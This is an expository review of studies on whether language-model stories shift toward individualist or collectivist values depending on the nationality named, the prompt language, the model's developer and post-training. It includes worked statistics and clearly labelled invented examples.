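Even with good questions, the judge could misread the story. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a judge may share assumptions with the model that wrote the story. If both treat leaving home at 18 as normal, the judge may not identify it as an individualist choice. The problem is most obvious when a model rates its own output, as GPT-4 did in Karinshak and colleagues' jury.

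To test whether a model overlooks individualism in its own stories, researchers could have two models write stories and rate both sets, then have people rate the same stories. Suppose people give both sets an average of 4 for individualism. If the first model gives its own stories an average of 3 and the other model's stories a 4, it is probably overlooking some of the individualism in its own. If it gives both sets a 3, it may be overlooking a kind of individualism common to both models' stories, or it may use the scale differently from people.

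Names could mislead a judge in two opposite ways. If Ruth became Mei and Milford became a town in China, the judge might count a family duty that the text never mentions, which would exaggerate the difference between countries. But Heine and colleagues describe research showing that people often judge members of a group against the rest of that group. For example, a professor who calls a colleague "not very bright" means by the standards of professors. A judge that did the same might rate Mei's sacrifice as mild for a Chinese story, which would hide a real difference.

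Researchers can test for both errors by changing only the names and scoring the story again. Any consistent change in the score must then come from the names. But the change is not always a mistake. Readers who know that eldest children in a certain place are expected to support their parents may correctly see a duty that an outsider would miss. Deleting the names before scoring would remove useful context along with the stereotype.

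So the raters should include people who know the cultures in the stories, and one panel per country may be too few. Bhagat and colleagues held separate focus groups for different parts of India, such as one for Gujarat and Rajasthan and another for Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The facilitator asked whether the stories matched the participants' experience of the place, contained stereotypes or resembled one another. Regional differences also matter for collectivism. In the study of suspicious coworkers, people from China's rice-growing areas were warier of their peers than those from wheat-growing areas, perhaps because rice farmers had to share water and labor.

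Human raters have response styles and reference groups too, so each panel should read stories from every country. Here is an invented example with one Japanese and one American story, each rated for collectivism from 1 to 5:

| | Japanese story | American story |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese readers | 3 | 2 |
| American readers | 4 | 3 |

If each panel had read only its own country's story, both stories would have scored 3 and seemed equally collectivist. When both panels read both stories, they agree that the Japanese story is one point more collectivist. Asking readers which of two stories is more collectivist would also work, since it does not require them to use the scale in the same way.

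### How many stories a sample is worth

A perfect judge could still give a misleading result if the stories come from too few prompts. Stories from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the fiftieth adds much less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they handle it by calculating an effective sample size:

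effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of stories, m is the number from each prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of two stories from the same prompt. ρ also equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, the scores of stories from one prompt are no more alike than those of stories from different prompts. If ρ is 1, every story from a given prompt gets the same score.

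The formula follows from the variance of an average. If n scores are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ² ÷ n. But when prompts affect scores, each story's score has a correlation of ρ with the scores of the m − 1 other stories from its prompt. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of stories by that amount.

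Suppose a researcher generates 500 stories from 10 prompts, so m is 50, and ρ is 0.5. The stories then carry as much information about the average score as 500 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 20, unrelated stories. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.44 points, compared with 0.09 for 500 unrelated stories. A difference of 0.3 points between two models could easily be luck with the larger margin, even though it would look convincing with the smaller one.

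Generating more stories from the same prompts barely helps. However many there are, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which in this case is 20. Writing more prompts helps much more, as the effective sizes for 500 stories show:

| ρ | 10 prompts, 50 stories each | 100 prompts, 5 stories each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 167 |
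| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The 0.5 is only an example, and researchers can estimate ρ from their own scores. ρ may differ between questions. A prompt about a family business could determine whether anyone has a duty but leave the ending open, so ρ would be higher for duty than for reconciliation.

The correction applies when researchers want to draw conclusions about prompts in general. Rettberg and Wigers had 50 stories for each country, all from one prompt, which is a reasonable sample of what gpt-4o-mini writes in response to that prompt. For a claim about the model's stories for that country in general, the same ρ of 0.5 would mean that those 50 stories provide only as much information as about two independent ones. They could not estimate ρ for a country from a single prompt, because that requires comparing scores across different wordings.

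## Naming a nationality or an identity in the prompt

Researchers can test whether a model adapts its stories to different cultures by changing one word of the prompt, for example from "American" to "Indian", and comparing the results. Several studies have done this with thousands of stories and found that names, foods and places change readily. They provide much less evidence about whether the characters' values change too.

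### Local names or a local plot

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story. Templated localization puts local names, foods and places into a plot that stays the same. Holistic localization changes the plot, values and themes as well.

They illustrate the difference with two pairs of stories about honesty. In the templated pair, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, and Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice. Both get too much change and go back to return it. In the holistic pair, Mark returns a five-dollar bill to a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, while Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai and turns around after a long night to return a passenger's bag. Even in the second pair, both men act alone and for the same reason, so a story can have a local plot without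 being more collectivist.

### Finding the words that mark a country

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models to write children's stories in English on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 stories. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much less capable than the best current models. Most of the topics, such as corruption and recognition, came from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's work and a theory of moral values, so cultural differences had a good chance of appearing in the stories.

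For each nationality, they then ranked every word by its normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how closely a word is tied to that nationality's stories. The usual formula is:

NPMI = ln[p(w, c) ÷ (p(w) × p(c))] ÷ −ln p(w, c)

Here p(w) is word w's share of all the text, p(c) is the share that comes from stories for country c, and p(w, c) is the share made up of w in stories for c. A word that is equally common everywhere scores 0. Suppose "Bergen" makes up one word in 10,000 and appears only in the Norwegian stories, which are 1/193 of the text. Its score for Norway is 5.26 ÷ 9.21, or about 0.57.

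To decide how many words to count as cultural markers, Bhatt and colleagues trained a program to identify the nationality from the story. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.968 on GPT-4o mini's stories. They then hid more and more of the top-ranked words until the program did no better than chance. They had to hide 9% of the vocabulary for Gemma and Llama 3.3, 11% for the two GPT models and 17% for Llama 3.1. Hiding random words lowered the score more slowly.

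These percentages are shares of the distinct words in all 193 sets of stories combined, including names and places that most countries' stories never use, so they do not mean that about 90% of each story stays the same. If there were 50,000 distinct words and the Norwegian stories used 10,000 of them, the top 11% would be 5,500 words and could cover more than half of the Norwegian vocabulary. The program was also trained on intact stories, in which names are easy clues. One trained on stories without the markers might have found subtler differences.

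### Two openings without their markers

Here are two invented openings:

- **Norwegian:** Ingrid lived in a small village near Bergen. She loved skiing, but her father wanted her to help at the bakery.
- **Kenyan:** Achieng lived in a small village near Kisumu. She loved running, but her father wanted her to help at the bakery.

We can compare the two openings by listing every run of four consecutive words in each, then dividing the number of runs they share by the number of different runs across both. This ratio is called Jaccard similarity. Each opening has 18 runs, and they share 10, so the similarity is 10 ÷ 26, or 0.38. If we replace the names, towns and sports with a blank, all 18 runs match and the similarity rises to 1.

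Suppose the Norwegian story continues "In the end she chose the team" and the Kenyan one "In the end she chose the bakery". Neither "team" nor "bakery" is typical of one country, so both words stay when the markers are blanked out. The longer texts then share 24 of 26 runs, a similarity of 0.92, although Ingrid put her own wish first and Achieng put her father's first.

The method could also hide a difference in values. If "obeyed" were much more common in Kenyan stories than in others, the method would treat it as a Kenyan marker and remove it along with the names.

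### How much the stories share

Real stories overlap far less than these two. The table gives the average similarity of two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic:

| Nationalities | Original | Markers hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Same | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

Hiding the markers made stories for different nationalities 28% more similar, whereas hiding the same number of random words halved their similarity. The other four models showed the same pattern, which Bhatt and colleagues interpret as evidence of a shared template. But even without their markers, two stories shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so GPT-4o mini was not filling in blanks in a fixed text.

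Comparing the two rows shows that the nationality in the prompt made a fairly small difference to the wording. Before any words were hidden, stories for different nationalities were 74% as similar to each other as stories for the same nationality, and hiding the markers raised this to 83%.

Some phrases did recur almost everywhere. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" appeared in stories for 192. Rettberg and Wigers reached a similar conclusion by reading plots instead of matching words. Their stories for 236 countries mostly added national symbols to the same plot. However, stories that teach children about a set topic tend to be formulaic, and neither study had people write stories from the same prompts.

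### Offensive markers

Bhatt and colleagues also checked the markers against SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes that people from each region had rated for offensiveness. Few markers matched, and the highest share for GPT-4o mini was 1.9%, for Australia. Of the 61 countries with any match, 42 had stereotypes that were neutral or inoffensive on average. The other 19 were mostly in Africa and West Asia. Tunisia and Syria had the highest average offensiveness, at 3.7 out of 5. The matches included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh.

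The ranking of countries is unreliable. The ten highest averages are all multiples of one-third, as they would be if each came from a single word rated by three people. The ranking also changes with the model, with Rwanda first for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 and Yemen first for Gemma. And because the words are rated without context, "violent" in a Syrian story would count the same whether it described a storm or a Syrian character.

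### What readers in India marked as wrong

A word list cannot tell whether a local detail is accurate. Bhagat and colleagues built their list of errors from readers' own complaints. Nine people at an Indian academic institution joined focus groups, and another 15 took part individually. They read GPT-4's stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in places they knew, and they explained what seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories:

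| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears an ornament meant only for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are full of decorations for one wedding |
| Cliché | Pupils in Rajasthan go to school in festival clothes |
| Oversimplification | A family eats "Kolkata fish curry" instead of a dish with a name |
| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
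| Linguistic inaccuracy | A word for an uncle refers to an aunt |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

For the main study, each of the 108 annotators read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in an Indian language. They highlighted each problem, chose a category and explained their choice. They marked 2,925 passages, or 5.4 per story. The models differed considerably:

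| Model | Errors per story | Cultural details per story | Share of details that were wrong | Relatability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors partly because it included the fewest details. Gemini included almost twice as many details and got a smaller share of them wrong. Ranking models only by errors per story would favor those whose stories have no specific setting.

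Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error each than those set in cities of a million or more. Cultural and factual errors increased the most, perhaps because the models had seen less text about small places. Aya was the only model that did not do worse on the smaller places.

Each story had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people from the same town would have marked the same passages. Bhagat and colleagues also had no human-written stories for comparison, and a writer from Delhi might make many mistakes about a village in Kerala.

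### Heritage, family and appearance

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,531 English bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. A typical prompt was "I am a christian father. Write a bedtime story for my child." Other prompts gave the parent's nationality or ethnicity, or only the parent's role. Two annotators listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) later extended this kind of analysis to eight languages.

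Attributes related to appearance were 55% more common in stories for girls than in stories for boys. Protagonists in girls' stories were more often "gentle" and "loving", while those in boys' stories were more often "adventurous" and "brave".

Rooein and colleagues also conclude that stories about non-Western children emphasize heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children do. Their detailed results support this better for some labels than for others. The strongest correlations were with ethnic and religious labels:

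| Label for the parent | Word describing the protagonist | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish | heritage | 0.48 |
| Jewish | tradition | 0.42 |
| African-American | heritage | 0.38 |
| Jewish | family | 0.30 |
| Latino | family | 0.25 |

Many of the children described by these nationality and identity labels would be American. When the prompt gave a nationality, the words most correlated with African protagonists were "wise" and "clever", and those most correlated with Asian protagonists were "pure" and "gentle", all at 0.10 or less. In one model's stories, "honor" and "grandfather" were weakly correlated with Middle Eastern nationalities, at 0.18 and 0.13. These results are little evidence that models give Egyptian or Indian parents stories about family.

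The scenery changed much more. Deserts were the setting for 61% of the stories for Egyptian parents and 76% for "Middle-Eastern" parents, and mountains were the setting for 99% of the stories for Tajik parents. A program could identify the parent's ethnicity from the text 85% of the time, but names such as Kofi and Mei would have made this easy.

Muthukumarana and colleagues provide broader evidence on gender from 62,873 stories by 16 models. Words for agency (initiative and independence) were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and words for communion (kindness and cooperation) were 6.7% less frequent. Communion word counts agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.67), but agency word counts agreed only weakly (0.25). We can therefore be more confident in the difference in communion than in the difference in agency.

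The prompts also named one of 35 countries. Sons' stories had more agency words for every country, but only 0.4% more for the Philippines, compared with 16% more for Iran. A comparison of countries should use the same mix of sons and daughters for each. Otherwise, a questionnaire that scores warmth as collectivist could make one country's stories look more collectivist just because more of them were for girls.

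### The South African test

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, describe a test of 112 prompts in which chatbots wrote about men's plans and women's emotions and relationships. The full paper, *Insidious by Design* (2026), shows that only 96 of the prompts were for stories, one for each combination of 12 names, two openings and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot). The character got out of bed in one opening and collected a school-leaving certificate in the other. The remaining 16 prompts were questions about economic development.

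Names that suggested race also changed the stories. Characters with Black African names tended to live in poorer areas and dream of rising out of them, motivated by their family's sacrifices. Mthokozisi, for example, makes his bed the way his grandmother taught him and keeps a notebook with a business idea, while Schalk, an Afrikaner, plans to register for university and join the engineering society.

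This evidence is much weaker than that from the larger studies. McKenna and Tshuma call their work exploratory and do not report how many stories fit each pattern. They also seem to draw some of their main contrasts between stories with different openings. Mthokozisi has just got out of bed, while Schalk appears to have just received his certificate, which is a more natural moment to make plans. A fairer comparison would generate many stories about each man from the same opening and count how often he has a plan.

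### More collectivist, or only more stereotyped?

A story can be full of heritage without being collectivist. Suppose Kofi wears kente cloth and honors his ancestors, then leaves home to become a drummer because he has always wanted to. Leo's story mentions no traditions, but he gives up football to look after his sister. Kofi's story would score higher on a count of heritage words, although Leo is the one who puts duty first. Mthokozisi's family makes sacrifices that help him pursue his own ambitions, so his story is collectivist in the stricter sense only if he owes them something in return.

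But a real change in values can also be a stereotype. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) had models answer as people of different nationalities and explain what they would feel in various situations. Llama 3.2 3B appealed to harmony when it answered as a Chinese person, to family obligations as an Indian and to individual concerns as an American. These answers differ in values, not just names, but the paper describes many of the model's assumptions as stereotypical. If every Indian daughter in a model's stories obeys her parents, the stories are both more collectivist and more stereotyped.

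*Insidious by Design* makes a related objection about African characters. In Ubuntu, an African philosophy, people become who they are through their relationships with others. The paper argues that characters defined by sacrifice and communal obligation show how African social life looks to an individualist outsider, rather than representing this idea. A high collectivism score would not answer that objection, because it does not measure whether the relationships would make sense to people who live in them.

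A good test would use a conflict that the small-town plot avoids. Researchers could ask for a story about a child who wins a place at a distant school while a grandparent needs care at home, and change only the nationality. Raters would then read the stories with the names and places removed and record whether the child stays, and why. They could also answer the question in *From We to Me* about whether family expectations outrank personal preferences. Finally, writers from each country would respond to the same prompt. Here are some invented results, showing how many children stay in every 100 stories:

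| Source | American stories | Indian stories | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 30 | 50 | The benchmark |
| Model A | 30 | 31 | Only the scenery changes |
| Model B | 31 | 52 | Values change about as much as in human stories |
| Model C | 30 | 95 | Values change, but into a stereotype |

Model B could still be relying on a stereotype if nearly all of the 52 children who stay are girls.

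No published study seems to have run this test. The closest material may be Bhagat and colleagues' stories, since one of their prompts asked for a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. The annotators marked errors rather than outcomes, but someone could still count how often each prevailed. That would show how the six models handle such conflicts in India, though not whether they handle them differently for other countries.

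So far, there is good evidence that naming a non-Western nationality in the prompt adds local detail and some stereotypes to a story, but poor evidence that it makes the story more collectivist.

### When a template is the right choice

Bhatt and colleagues accept that templated localization can be appropriate when the aim is to keep the content and make it more familiar. For example, a nurse in Nairobi may want Kenyan names and snacks in a story that teaches children with diabetes what to do when they feel shaky, but a new plot could change the medical advice. Templated localization can also suit a math problem about sharing fruit, or a story that schools in several countries want their pupils to discuss together.

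A template is also easier to check. Someone who knows Nairobi can review five names and two snacks in a minute, but to check a new plot they have to judge whether a family there would behave that way. The details still need to be right, because a snack with too little sugar to help would make the diabetes story dangerous even if the plot stayed the same.

How we judge a story should depend on how the request was worded. Bhatt and colleagues asked for stories *for* a child of a given nationality, and an Indian child may well enjoy an ordinary story about honesty with a cricket match in it. A parent who asks for an Indian story probably expects more than that, so the same story would be a poor response to that request.

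## The language of the prompt, the origin of the model and its training

Many people ask for a story without naming a nationality. The language they write in, such as Spanish or Swahili, might still affect whether the story favors the individual or the group, as might the choice between a Chinese and an American model. The training that turned the model into an assistant might also have an effect. Researchers have studied all three possible causes, but mostly with questionnaires or measures of how much stories vary. Very few have checked whose goals come first in the stories themselves.

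### Separating language from nationality

If a model's Chinese story about a Chinese family differs from its English story about an American one, the cause could be the language or the nationality. To separate them, researchers need stories about both families in both languages. Here are some invented results, showing how many protagonists in every 100 stories give up a wish because their parents object:

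| Language of the prompt | American family | Chinese family |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 30 |
| Chinese | 25 | 35 |

Naming a Chinese family adds 10 in either language, and writing in Chinese adds 5 for either family. Someone who compared only the American family in English with the Chinese family in Chinese would find a difference of 15 and could easily attribute all of it to the language.

The *BIASEDTALES-ML* dataset contains the stories needed for a table like this. In each prompt, a parent describes the family and asks for a bedtime story for a six-year-old. The researchers combined 27 nationalities, six religious traditions (counting atheism), two social classes, and three terms each for the parent and the child, which makes 2,916 descriptions. Native speakers put the prompts into English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Three small models, Qwen-3-8B,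 Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, each wrote five stories per description in each language, for a total of 349,920.

The published analysis, however, mostly compares stories for boys with stories for girls. Another model listed the adjectives describing each protagonist, and the researchers sorted them into groups such as agency, intellect and communality (warmth toward others). For each group they calculated:

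S = ln(share of adjectives in boys' stories ÷ share in girls' stories)

A score of 0 means that a word group is equally common in boys' and girls' stories, and 0.69 means that it is twice as common in boys' stories. For both 8B models, communal words were more common in girls' stories in every language. Llama-3.1-8B used more agency words in boys' stories, especially in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen used more intellect words in them, especially in Arabic and Russian. Llama's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, whereas Qwen's pattern was similar across most languages.

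So the language affected the characters' personalities as well as the scenery. But S cannot be used to compare individualism between languages, because it compares boys and girls within a language. Suppose agency words made up 10% of the adjectives in boys' stories and 5% in girls' stories in Korean, but 20% and 10% in Spanish. S would be 0.69 in both languages, although the Spanish protagonists would be described as independent or bold twice as often.

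In Llama-3.1-8B's stories, words such as "obedient" and "diligent" were more typical of Muslim families, and playful or affectionate words were more typical of Christian ones. This is the finding closest to collectivist values, but it is an effect of the religious label in the prompt, not of the prompt's language.

The Swahili results need particular caution because only 49.3% of the outputs that should have been in Swahili passed an automatic language check, and only 31.3% did for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers excluded the rest, so their results describe an unusual subset of what a Swahili-speaking parent would get. In a sample of 800 stories across all eight languages, two annotators found at least partial support in the text for 85.6% of the extracted traits, but they relied on translation tools for languages they did not know.

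### Proverbs in 15 languages

Another way to test the effect of language is to keep a story's lesson the same across languages. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3 write short stories based on 414 proverbs. Each model wrote one story from an English or Arabic proverb and another from its counterpart in a different language, which produced 6,346 pairs of stories across 15 languages.

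The researchers compared the two stories in each pair using the same kind of similarity score that Wu and Piper used for morals. The stories remained similar, with an average score of 0.87 for Llama-3. They usually kept the same lesson, but the characters and their situations often changed.

One Arabic proverb is "The dogs bark but the caravan moves on." In the story written from the Arabic, Ahmed and his caravan get through a hard desert journey with help from an unexpected companion. In the story written from the German version, a romance writer pursues his ambitions despite distractions. The change from a shared journey to a personal project looks like a move toward individualism.

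A second example is harder to classify. When given an Arabic proverb about finding good in misfortune, a model wrote about a granddaughter and her grandparents coping with illness. When given the English counterpart, about an ill wind, it wrote about a girl and her community making the best of a disrupted football match. Both stories involve other people, but the second shows goodwill among neighbors rather than care within a family. The second story is probably less collectivist by Talhelm and colleagues' definition, even though more people take part.

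Alshaalan and colleagues chose these examples because the lesson stayed the same while the roles changed. They also ranked pairs by a score that rewarded both features and examined the top 500. In 96% of those, different characters took the active role, and in 69% power shifted between characters. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary pairs, since the ranking favored pairs with such changes.

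For the full set, the researchers scored the words for people and things by their closeness to "dominant", "leader" and "control" minus their closeness to "weak", "victim" and "oppressed". The people and things that acted scored about the same in both conditions, while those acted upon scored lower when the proverb came from another language. This is some evidence that power relations change, but not that they become more individualist, since an ambitious executive and a grandmother whom everyone obeys could both score high.

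Two stories written from the same proverb in the same language would also rarely have identical characters, and the main comparisons do not show how much such stories would differ. The image in the proverb can change with the language too. For example, an Arabic proverb about a man who roasts a falcon because he does not know its worth has an English counterpart about missing the water when the well runs dry. A story about a falcon will have different characters from one about a drought.

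Overall, the proverb study found large changes in detail, some changes in who acts, and no consistent move toward the individual or the group.

### The dispute over English and Chinese prompts

The best-known evidence that language affects individualism comes from questionnaires. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT gave more interdependent answers in Chinese and more independent ones in English, and that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same difference. Lu, Song and Zhang ran each test 100 times per language on GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). Both models are now obsolete.

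In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and they chose pairs with more overlap when prompted in Chinese. In another test, which is closer to storytelling, the models estimated how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults, and they gave higher probabilities in Chinese. A model that rates change in relationships as more likely might also write more reconciliations, but nobody seems to have tested this.

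The researchers also had the models choose advertising slogans. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT tended to choose an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" when prompted in English. The effect can therefore extend beyond rating scales, although choosing a slogan is much simpler than writing a plot.

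Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the results with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They used 30 to 60 items in each of their four main experiments, more than in the original tests, and found no overall effect of language. A few models responded to language on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. Sun and Wang conclude that the original results depended on the models and items used.

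Their study is not an exact replication. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the same psychological scales, and they also made the models justify each answer. In one experiment, on whether people's behavior comes from their personality or their situation, they instructed the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. According to Dolan, a similar instruction made Lu and colleagues' English results look much like their Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden an effect of language. This problem does not seem to affect the 60 items based on collectivism scales, which also showed no overall effect.

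A third study, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found effects in both directions. It ran eight tasks on GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, 100 times for each combination of model and language. When the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, the language shifted their answers in the direction that research on people would predict. But when they described pictures, they paid more attention to context in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern. Similarly, in a language test in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Claude's and Gemini's advice shifted in opposite directions.

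The language of the prompt can change a model's answers, but the direction of the change depends on the model and the task. Several studies that Hu and colleagues cite suggest that models process the same concept in much the same way in every language, which may explain why some effects are weak. For stories, we can say only that a Chinese prompt might lead some models to write a more collectivist plot.

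### Is DeepSeek more collectivist?

Even if the prompt's language has no reliable effect, the developer's country might matter, because companies choose the training text, write the guidelines for answers and decide which users to serve. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave answers that fitted a collectivist culture better than those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The study did not include stories.

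Segerer gave DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 a standard questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people, and the models rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to them. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek would score higher on concern for others and lower on power and achievement. DeepSeek did score lower on power and achievement, but it did not score higher on concern for others, which all three models rated highly.

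The estimate for power and achievement was −2.08 in log-odds, which means DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating were about one-eighth (e^−2.08 ≈ 0.125) of what they would have been without this special effect. The 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.096, or from about one two-hundredth to nine-tenths, so the effect could be very large or barely noticeable.

DeepSeek's explanations also suggest that the result reflects how chatbots describe themselves rather than culture. DeepSeek rejected one description with "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions", while Gemini described its own usefulness as a kind of success and chose "a little like me". A model that denies having ambitions can still write a story about a ruthless entrepreneur. Segerer acknowledges that the difference could come from how DeepSeek's developers wanted a chatbot to behave.

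A small exploratory test of three open models also found a modest difference. On a questionnaire about independent and interdependent selves, the Chinese models Qwen 2.5-7B and Yi 1.5-9B scored as slightly more interdependent than the French model Mistral 7B, but all three scored high on both measures. Because the test included only one Western model, it cannot distinguish a cultural difference from a peculiarity of Mistral.

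Larger comparisons point the other way. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, one on moral values and one on whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, are ever justifiable. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 actions, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

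The moral questionnaire is a weaker test because even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Some of the models' apparent American lean may therefore come from how answers vary within each country, although Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned further that way than the Chinese average did.

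*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used Hofstede's latest survey to test DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and four OpenAI models. The prompts were in English or Chinese and named the United States, China or no country. Both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to those of the United States than to those of China in all six conditions. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 closely matched China, when prompted in Chinese with no country named. These comparisons combine six cultural dimensions, so they do not measure individualism separately.

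Chinese models also differ from one another. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts matched Hofstede's description of China on every dimension, but DeepSeek's often did not. For example, DeepSeek's answers showed a low acceptance of hierarchy, similar to that of the American models. One suggested reason is that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind, but this is a guess.

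Karinshak and colleagues did find their Chinese models more collectivist than their American ones, but they used older models and a different language for each group. A model from a European developer does not necessarily default to European values either. *The American Ghost in the Machine* included Mistral Large among eight models, most of which were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the United States was also the best-matched country across all the models, by a wide margin.

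### Comparing stories by developer

There is much less evidence from fiction, although suitable stories exist. *CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) collects 25,920 film synopses written by the American model Llama-3-8B and the French model Mistral-7B. Half are in English and half in French, and the prompts also varied the nationality of the imagined screenwriter, the genre, the period and the protagonist's gender. Like that of BiasedTales-ML, this design can separate the effects of language, nationality and model.

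So far Escouflaire has reported only results about gender, such as that male characters are more often detectives and female characters more often journalists. The dataset also lists each character's relationships, including family members, employers and enemies. A researcher could use it to compare how often French and American models give heroes a family, then read the synopses to see whether the family ever stops the hero from doing what they want.

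Genre would matter in such a comparison. In a sample synopsis, the spy Colette Dumont infiltrates a cardinal's inner circle, confronts her own demons and tries to prevent a war with help from an ally. Many people would expect a plot like this from an action film by any writer, so the romances and dramas are probably a better place to look for national differences.

The proverb stories are slight evidence that a developer's country makes little difference to content. Alshaalan and colleagues compared pairs of models and found similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88. The highest score was for Phi-3, from the American company Microsoft, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. But these scores measure only similarity, not how individualist or collectivist the stories are.

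Russell and colleagues' collection would allow a more current comparison, since it includes stories that newer American and Chinese models wrote from the same prompts. But even a clear difference between the two groups would not prove that the developers' culture caused it. The companies also use different training text and methods, and two Chinese models are a small sample.

### Post-training and the loss of variety

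Researchers can find out what training does by comparing checkpoints, versions of one model saved at different stages. The base model is the pretrained version.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. The researchers cut 3,500 stories at four points each and had each of ten checkpoints write five continuations from every cut, for a total of 70,000 per checkpoint. Four checkpoints were from OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The other six were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

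One study found that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. The prompts may account for part of the difference, because the base models received only the story so far, while the post-trained models were also told to finish it in the same tone and style. The finding is still consistent with the stock plots that assistants write, but it does not show which plots become more common.

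*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and it attributes most of the loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method. The study used only small models. Combining a post-trained model's predictions with its base model's during writing typically restored some variety without making the stories worse.

Training may make stories more alike because the people who rate answers prefer safe, familiar ones, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward models' scores with human ratings of open-ended answers. The highest correlation was 0.404 for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.172 for one from the developer Skywork. If training with a poor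 reward model makes stories more alike, the cause could be the reward model's errors rather than people's tastes.

*Artificial Hivemind* also claims that different models give strikingly similar answers, and that only changes to training can fix this. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim about training and the paper's main example, that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. They did not find the two clusters when they reanalyzed the answers, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They do not settle whether the similarity between models is real.

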